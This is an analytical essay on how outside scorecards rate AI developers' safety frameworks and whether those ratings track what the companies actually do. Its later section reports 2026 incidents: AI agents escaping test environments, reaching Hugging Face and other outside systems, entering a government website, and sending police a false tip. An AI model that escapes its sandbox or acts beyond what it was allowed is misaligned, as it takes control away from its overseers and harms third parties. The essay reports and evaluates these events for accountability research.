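To find out whether a scorecard improves companies' conduct, researchers have to compare changes in conduct at companies it covers with changes at similar companies it doesn't. They also have to compare the conduct of high-scoring and low-scoring companies to find out whether the scorecard is a good measure. A rise in the average score doesn't establish either, since better paperwork and the departure of the worst companies can each produce it.

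A scorecard that improves companies' conduct can look as if it measured their commitment badly. Suppose low scorers respond to criticism by improving until they behave as well as everyone else. A researcher who compares the original scores with conduct three years later will find no relation between them, even if the scores were accurate when published. She could avoid this mistake by measuring conduct at the time of scoring, before companies have had a chance to react. Conversely, a high score can bring a company better applicants and more investment, which help it improve. The score then predicts good conduct that it partly caused, even if the company was no more committed than its rivals when the rater first assessed it.

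## How AI developers' policies are scored

When Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four AI companies had published a safety framework, and another 13 had promised at an international summit in Seoul to write one. Twelve developers have since published frameworks, and several outside bodies score them. Whether a high score is a sign that a developer would delay a profitable model if its framework required it depends partly on what each rater reads and how it turns that material into a number.

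### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI scores only a developer's safety framework, not its research papers or its model cards, which are reports on particular models. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a formal commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how its testers searched for dangers nobody had anticipated. If its current framework doesn't mention this practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it.

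The 65 criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Stelling and colleagues adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Its score for a group is a weighted average of its scores on that group's criteria, and the four groups count equally towards the total.

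One criterion asks whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every type of risk it covers. A description in words is enough. Three developers scored as follows:

| Developer | What its framework contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outcomes to prevent for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | 75% |
| xAI | A figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but nothing for losing control of a model | 50% |
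| Google DeepMind | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition | 10% |

Meta's 75% has little effect on its total. No company scored above 10% on a related criterion, which requires a tolerance that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Almost every company scored zero for explaining how it had set its tolerance. Meta scored 22% across all the criteria on setting a risk tolerance, 27% for analysing and evaluating risks, and 21% overall.

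Meta's 75% shows that it has written down the outcomes it wants to prevent, but not that it would hold back a model to prevent them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could therefore score well with a clearly defined danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

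#### Results

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
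| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to a failing exam mark.

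Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Some of the best provisions come from companies with low totals. Naver scored 10% overall but 90% for board oversight of risk, tied with OpenAI for the highest score, because its framework leaves the final decision to the board or a risk management committee. Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as evidence that higher scores are feasible. It shows that companies are willing to write each of these provisions down, but no company has yet had to carry them all out together.

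Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between 18% and 54% could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". A validity study would have to test that assumption. Research on KLD's environmental ratings found little support for a similar one, since the number of strengths in a company's rating did not predict how much it later polluted.

SaferAI's ranking also leaves out companies that have no framework. It omits the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, both of which had promised in Seoul to publish one but hadn't. Cohere, which did publish one, comes last.

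#### Who assigned the scores

One researcher scored the criteria in the first three groups, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process can't produce a measure of inter-rater reliability, because only one person scored each criterion from scratch. Stelling and colleagues report no kappa or intraclass correlation in their description of the method. A reviewer who sees a colleague's score and reasoning may also accept a judgement she wouldn't have reached alone. The team has published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores (65 for each of twelve companies), so readers can check them.

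METR, a research organisation that helped to popularise safety frameworks, has reviewed the same twelve companies' frameworks, which allows a rough comparison. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its report, lists which frameworks contain certain provisions but doesn't score them. It lists eight companies with conditions for halting the development of a model, and xAI isn't one of them. But SaferAI gave xAI 50%, the joint highest score, for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short. Stelling and colleagues called xAI's wording heavily hedged, since the company says only that it "may" shut a system down. METR and SaferAI may not disagree, because SaferAI's criterion also covers withdrawing a model already in use, and METR does list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. Still, readers could reach different conclusions about whether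 xAI had promised to stop developing a dangerous model, depending on which organisation's assessment they read.

METR found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks, so a scorecard that gave a point for having such a provision would give it to all of them. SaferAI avoids this by scoring the details. For example, Anthropic scored 75% and eight companies scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk.

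#### SaferAI's help with G42's framework

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It scored 90% for its risk committee, external audits and arrangements for staff to report concerns.

SaferAI advised G42 on its policy, and a company that gets help from its rater is likely to learn what the rater looks for. The governance rating firm ISS had a similar conflict of interest when it sold companies advice on improving their scores. SaferAI's advice may also have improved the policy, and G42 may follow the policy. Leaving G42 out wouldn't change the median of 18%, but it would lower the highest score for a risk committee from 54% to Meta's 25%.

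#### Comparing SaferAI's editions

SaferAI has rated companies since 2024, but it has changed its method. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an early version graded companies out of 5, and all of them scored far below 4, the threshold for a strong rating. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Meta's score had risen from 14% to 22% in a year. Meta may have improved its policy, but SaferAI has also stopped counting documents other than the framework, which could raise or lower a company's score. Stelling and colleagues say they now keep the method fixed so that readers can compare scores over time.

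### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers on a much wider range of evidence. The Summer 2026 edition of its scorecard, published in July 2026, is the fourth and latest. It covers nine companies and sorts evidence available up to 3 June 2026 into 37 indicators across six domains.

Five companies answered the institute's 35-question survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The seven expert reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

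Because there are no fixed weights within a domain, reviewers can grade the same evidence very differently. Suppose a company has a good whistleblowing policy but has punished people who spoke up. A reviewer who cares most about the policy might give the company a C (2.0), and one who cares most about its record might give it an F (0). The average is 1.0, a D, the same result as if both reviewers had given it a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

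| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety Frameworks | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
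| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Small differences in these grades may mean very little. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the winter edition to 2.28, which lowered its grade on the scorecard from C+ to C, though the report's discussion of the results still lists it as a C+.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, yet both ranked above xAI, which has one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment, and some reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI lost points for harm that had already happened, including the reported use of its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. A scorecard that rated only published frameworks would have ranked xAI above both companies.

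#### Policy, practice and outcome

The table sorts the index's indicators by what they mainly assess, to show how much of the index concerns written policy. We count signing a public pledge as policy and testing a model as practice. We count safety test results and the record of serious incidents as outcomes.

| Domain | Policy | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 6 | 0 |
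| Current Harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 5 |

The policy indicators outside the Safety Frameworks domain cover a company's strategy for extreme risks, its legal structure, two aspects of its whistleblowing policy, its published rules for how its models should behave, and three public pledges or statements. Some indicators could go in more than one column. The one on reporting serious incidents, for example, covers both a company's promises and its record, but it appears under practice in the table.

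Twelve of the 37 indicators, about a third, concern policy. Policy counts for more than a third of the overall score because the six domains have equal weight and one of them consists entirely of policy. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, policy would make up 40% of the score, practice 51% and outcomes 9%.

The 20 practice indicators also depend partly on paperwork. Much of the evidence for them comes from companies' own reports and survey answers, which the institute can't verify. One of the 20 is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Some practices demand very little of a developer, such as publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. Others come closer to testing commitment, because outside experts given access to a model before release can find a problem that delays it, and protecting an employee who criticises the company can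 embarrass its executives.

Four of the five outcome indicators are sets of standard tests, known as benchmarks, that check things such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. One reviewer said that passing them showed only "basic functionality". Only the indicator on major safety incidents records harm to people outside a test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

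Because some leaders' public statements contrasted with their companies' behaviour, the institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That is a reason to give practice more weight, but each of the index's reviewers decides how much weight to give it.

### Other scorecards and a proposed rubric

Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven developers on his website AI Lab Watch, which covers much more than safety frameworks. Their ranking varied by subject. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. For planning, Google DeepMind led with 26%, Anthropic scored 14%, and OpenAI and xAI scored zero. An overall score does not show this difference between sharing information about risks and planning for them.

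The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much developers disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the third edition, for 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

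The fall may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which added new indicators and covered some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, rather than to companies becoming more secretive. If ten companies averaged 58 points and three newcomers scored 14 each, the average of all thirteen would be about 48, even if the original ten disclosed as much as before.

The transparency index is meant to measure disclosure, which makes its claim easier to defend than that of a scorecard of commitment. A company may carry out internal audits even if SaferAI finds no mention of them in its framework. But if a company hasn't disclosed what data it used to train a model, that lack of disclosure is itself what the index measures. Exame points out that a company's openness doesn't show whether its model is good.

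Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for safety frameworks but did not use it to grade any company. Stelling and colleagues describe it as seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They think broad criteria such as robustness identify important qualities but don't specify what a company must do to meet them. They expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on the broader rubric too. Having different people apply both rubrics would test that.

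### How closely the scorecards agree

SaferAI's paper and the Summer 2026 index both cover five developers. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly they order them. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The first step is to square the difference between each company's two ranks:

| Developer | SaferAI | Rank | Future of Life Institute | Rank | Difference squared |
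|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2.28 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 0.65 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With n companies, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

This correlation is much higher than the average of 0.54 between ESG raters, but it comes from five companies instead of 924. Of the 120 possible rankings of five companies, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree this closely about 4% of the time.

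The correlation is also sensitive to small changes in scores. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, xAI came fourth of the five companies with 1.17 and Meta came fifth with 1.10. The correlation between that edition and the same SaferAI scores is only 0.7. If Google DeepMind had scored slightly higher than Meta on SaferAI's scale, the correlation with the summer edition would be 1.

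The two raters also assessed different versions of some frameworks. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, but by the time the institute collected its evidence, Anthropic had replaced it with a version that had a weaker promise to pause development. Such differences would normally make scores agree less, so they don't explain the high correlation, but they make it harder to interpret. If the ranking hardly changed when the texts did, the raters may have detected lasting differences between the companies, or the companies' reputations may have influenced both sets of scores.

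The two scorecards are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers did the grading. In another domain, it used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The borrowing from SaferAI probably isn't the main reason the scorecards agree, because averaging the Institute's letter grades from its other five domains puts the five companies in the same order. But both raters depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

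By Campbell and Fiske's test, SaferAI's ranking should agree more closely with the institute's grades for safety frameworks than with its grades for current harms, a domain with no policy indicators. The correlation is 0.9 for safety frameworks and about 0.8 for current harms. The second correlation may be high because companies with better frameworks cause less harm. Reviewers may also give a company they respect better grades in every domain, as the commercial raters in Berg and colleagues' study seemed to do. With only five companies, the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 is too small to help decide between these explanations.

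### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the institute placed Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch also scored Google DeepMind higher, at 20% overall to Meta's 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta describes in more detail how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind more often uses discretionary wording, such as saying that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count things outside the framework, such as safety research and model cards.

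Berg and colleagues would call this a difference in scope. It explains part of the reversal, because a company can test its models more thoroughly than a rival while promising less in its written policy. The institute gave Google DeepMind better grades than Meta in all six domains, including a C+ to Meta's D+ for assessing the risks of current models.

However, scope can't explain the grades for safety frameworks, because the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's own indicators there and still gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The gap was wider in the winter edition, where Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to levels set by the research organisation RAND. They criticised Meta for its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks and for not giving its board power over releases. They may have given these points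 more weight than SaferAI did, or read later versions of the frameworks.

A different judgement on one or two heavily weighted criteria might have changed the order of the two companies in SaferAI's own ranking. Meta's scores for the four groups add up to 85 and Google DeepMind's to 82, and individual scores move in steps of 10 to 25 points.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 index, the first edition to include it. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework isn't suited to how the company develops models, according to a report carried by NDTV. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their leading models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet.

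The objection that scoring favors developers who keep their models closed has some force. One indicator covers whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once customers have their own copy. Under another, developers earn credit for publishing a chatbot's standing instructions, but people who run an open model themselves can write their own. A mark that identifies text or images as a model's output is also easier to enforce when the developer runs the model.

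But these indicators can't explain most of Mistral's result. None of them is in the domains for safety frameworks, existential safety or governance, and Mistral got an F in all three. A developer of open models can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but got no response to its survey. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher than Mistral.

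How a scorecard should treat open models depends on what it is meant to measure. If it measures commitment, deducting points for the lack of a control that open models can't have reveals little about whether a company keeps its promises. If it measures risk to the public, the missing control matters whatever the reason, since a developer can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A rubric for commitment could instead score what the developer promises to check before releasing a model, and whether it would withhold the model if the results were bad.

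## Have AI developers acted as their policies say?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House about the safety and security of their models. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

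In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sixteen companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators that used the original wording. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%.

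Unlike SaferAI, the researchers looked for evidence of what companies had done after making a promise. But they used only what companies had published about themselves, leaving out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because companies could control their scores by choosing what to disclose. A company could therefore earn a point by describing a security programme that its staff ignored, and it would have kept the point even if a newspaper had exposed this.

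The study also can't show that the promises changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in 2022 would get the points for testing without any extra effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's. The six with the highest White House scores (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) also had higher framework scores than the other two, Nvidia and Cohere. Two unrelated rankings would divide the companies this way about 4% of the time, so this is some evidence that companies with better-scored policies keep more of their promises. But companies score higher in both studies if they publish a lot. The six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.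 Two of the 30 indicators concern a forum for sharing information, so membership probably earned them points directly.

### Undone or undisclosed

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment had three indicators, covering security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five together earned about eight of the 48 points available to all sixteen.

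A zero here may mean that a company left its weights unprotected, or that it protected them but didn't say so. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description might help a thief. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The researchers could also have missed a document, since companies often retire old pages or make them hard to find.

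Suppose 60 out of 100 companies protect their model weights well, and 15 of those 60 publish enough to earn the points. The other 85 companies score zero, but 45 of them also protect their weights well. Learning that a company scored zero would then lower the chance that it protects its weights well only from 60% to 53%.

A zero for public reporting is much stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the companies promised to publish things such as their models' limitations and safety evaluations. A company that publishes nothing has broken that promise, even if it tests carefully. The overall average combines both sorts of zero, so it doesn't show that companies broke 47% of their promises.

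### Breaches that outsiders can see

The best-documented breaches are failures to publish. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised, and SaferAI's framework score for xAI does not reflect the omission. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

Publishing a document requires little sacrifice, so failing to publish is stronger evidence about a company's commitment than publishing is. If 95% of committed companies and 90% of uncommitted ones publish, as in an earlier example, learning that a company has not published halves the odds that it is committed, because 5% of committed companies fail to publish, compared with 10% of uncommitted ones.

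Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone agrees not to criticise the company, is harder to classify. It may not break the company's whistleblowing policy, which can protect an engineer who reports a danger to her manager or a regulator even if a contract forbids her to discuss it in public. But an engineer who sees Meta enforce such a contract against a former colleague may decide to say nothing to anyone, so the company could follow both documents and still discourage the reports that the policy is meant to protect.

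Some policies are written so loosely that a company can hardly break them. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure linking danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. xAI could therefore release a model that crossed a threshold, and OpenAI could release one against the group's advice, without either release counting as a breach of policy.

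How a company interprets a limit can matter as much as how the limit is worded. Anthropic's chief executive didn't know how the military had used the company's model, but he said the use did not violate its "red lines" because a human had made the final decision. That may be correct if the limit covers only weapons that act without human approval. A customer who read the limit more broadly would have expected the company to find out more before answering.

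### When a company weakens its own policy

A company can also avoid a breach by changing the policy before it has to act on it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

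The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. These four companies have the highest scores on its index. A company can only weaken a pledge it has made, so a simple count of weakened pledges would make a company with no safety framework look more reliable than Anthropic.

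The institute says some of the companies justified the change by pointing to competitors, which is a reasonable argument. If a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, a company that takes fewer precautions may produce the dangerous model just as soon. The careful developer would also lose the revenue that pays for its safety research.

A pledge that depends on competitors will rarely apply. If every developer would pause only when it had a significant lead, the pledge could bind no more than one of them at a time, and it would bind none in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, and warn that this could let standards fall across the industry.

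In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, all three would require several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and some in China, to stop at the same time on terms that all could verify. None offered to stop first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause. These statements are consistent with the companies' explanation that competition is the obstacle, but they don't yet oblige any company to act.

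A developer can avoid keeping a promise by revising its policy, without ever breaching it. Suppose a developer promised in 2024 to stop if a model passed a certain threshold. In 2026, its tests show a model close to the threshold. It adds a condition about competitors to the policy and carries on after the model passes the threshold. The developer complied with its policy in 2024, when complying required no sacrifice, and again in 2026, but it never stopped as it had originally promised.

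A developer may have good reason to revise its policy, such as learning that a threshold was too vague to apply or that a test didn't measure what it was meant to. Announcing the change also gives critics a chance to object, which they wouldn't have if the company quietly ignored the old rule. Stelling and colleagues note that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

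The timing and direction of changes are some evidence of whether companies were only correcting mistakes in their early policies. If they were, some changes should have made costly limits stricter. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models and sought defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind did add manipulation and misalignment to its framework, so changes have gone in both directions. But the promises to pause and the military bans were among the commitments with the most money at stake, and both became weaker.

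Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These views may have influenced their wording, such as the complaint about a "moving goalpost". They matter less for the finding, which anyone can check by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

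### Safeguards on released models

Tests of a developer's models are a useful check on its policy scores, because rewriting a document doesn't improve a model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

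| Developer | SaferAI's framework score | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | FAR.AI's test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | Held |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | Held |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | Failed for under $300 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | Failed for under $300 |

The two developers with the best policy scores also had the models that held up in the test. We'd expect this if the scores reflected real differences in practice, but with four companies it would happen by chance one time in six. The test also didn't distinguish between Google DeepMind and xAI, although their index scores are far apart.

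Another monthly ranking showed a similar contrast between Anthropic and xAI. In August 2026, F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest on its list. But these scores can change sharply from one month to the next. F5 Labs (2026) gave the older Grok 4.3 only 16.25 in July, and the August ranking gave it 70.28. Either the test or the model's protections must have changed a great deal in between, so a researcher comparing policy scores with these results could get a different answer depending on the month used.

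Newer measures also include how useful a model remains. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. Artificial Analysis launched it alongside a list of model risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both develop models.

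Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models itself, without separate safety filters. This reflects what a determined user could do with a downloaded model, but not how well an open developer protects the customers who use its own service. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst on a different measure, of how models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. Axios reports Mistral's objection to the AI Safety Index, which is that business customers can build in the specific safety controls they need. That objection also applies to comparisons like these if readers treat them as measures of commitment.

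Good safeguards require some sacrifice, because they take engineers' time and a cautious model sometimes refuses harmless questions from paying customers. But a developer with more money can build them more easily, however committed it is. The tests also cover only the protections that customers encounter. A company can sell a well-protected model and still lose control of an experimental one in its own laboratory.

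### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an OpenAI test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had left their test environments and reached three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

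Four advocacy groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cite news reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also refers to reports that several developers were investigating thousands of possible incidents. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

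The July incidents are a useful test of the scorecards because the raters could not have considered them. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and SaferAI scored older documents. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. If we simply counted known incidents, the companies with the highest-rated policies would seem to have behaved worst.

That conclusion would be premature, because the number of known incidents depends on how much a developer tests, how closely it watches its agents and how much it tells the public. The invented figures below show how misleading the count can be.

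| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Times an agent reaches an outside system | 40 | 100 |
| Incidents the developer notices | 32 | 20 |
| Incidents it discloses | 32 | 10 |
| Actual incidents per 1,000 runs | 2 | 10 |

The first developer has disclosed more than three times as many incidents as the second, but the second has five times as many incidents per test. A rater who deducted points for each disclosed incident would penalize the first developer for monitoring its agents and reporting the results honestly. Companies would soon notice that they could protect their scores by monitoring less carefully.

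Explaining all of OpenAI's record this way would be too generous. Its own monitoring didn't alert it to the Hugging Face attack, which came to light because the victim was vigilant. OpenAI and the California Attorney General also disagree about how open the company has been since. OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The Attorney General alleges that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

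A high policy score doesn't guarantee that a developer can control its models, since the two highest scorers both lost control of theirs. But we can't conclude that the scores fail to separate better developers from worse ones without comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, including how many tests each ran. OpenAI argued in a statement to CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If that is true, knowing that a developer had an incident barely helps us compare it with others.

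The incidents are also ambiguous evidence of commitment. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. If managers ignored the signs because investigating would have delayed a model, that would be strong evidence that the company was not committed to its policy. If they missed the signs because of poor monitoring, the company may have been willing to follow its policy but unable to. The state favours the first explanation, blaming a culture that puts growth above safety and accusing OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

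If a court found that OpenAI broke its internal policies, scorecard raters would have had little chance of predicting it, because they can't read a company's unpublished documents. They could only compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened. California calls those assurances misleading, including the claim that OpenAI tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

The raters did better at identifying weaknesses shared across the industry. Stelling and colleagues had found that measures against losing control of a model were "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use began. Both drew on evidence from before July. A regulator who had read these findings would have known which practices to examine, though she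 couldn't have used the rankings to decide which company to inspect first.

### When breaking a company's own policy is illegal

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer counts as large if it has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state's Attorney General can sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

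The law lets each company decide most of what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune that developers may choose their own rules but must then follow them. Developers can also change those rules. They have to update their frameworks every year and report major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law therefore makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its policy, but it doesn't stop the company from doing so.

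The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, or 0.6% of the lowest revenue that qualifies a developer as large. If delaying a profitable model would cost far more than that, the fine alone gives the company little reason to keep its promise. Bad publicity or a court order might matter more. So SB 53 makes it somewhat more expensive for a company to make a precise promise it doesn't intend to keep, but probably not expensive enough to make a high framework score strong evidence of commitment.

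The first public accusation came within weeks, in February, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026).

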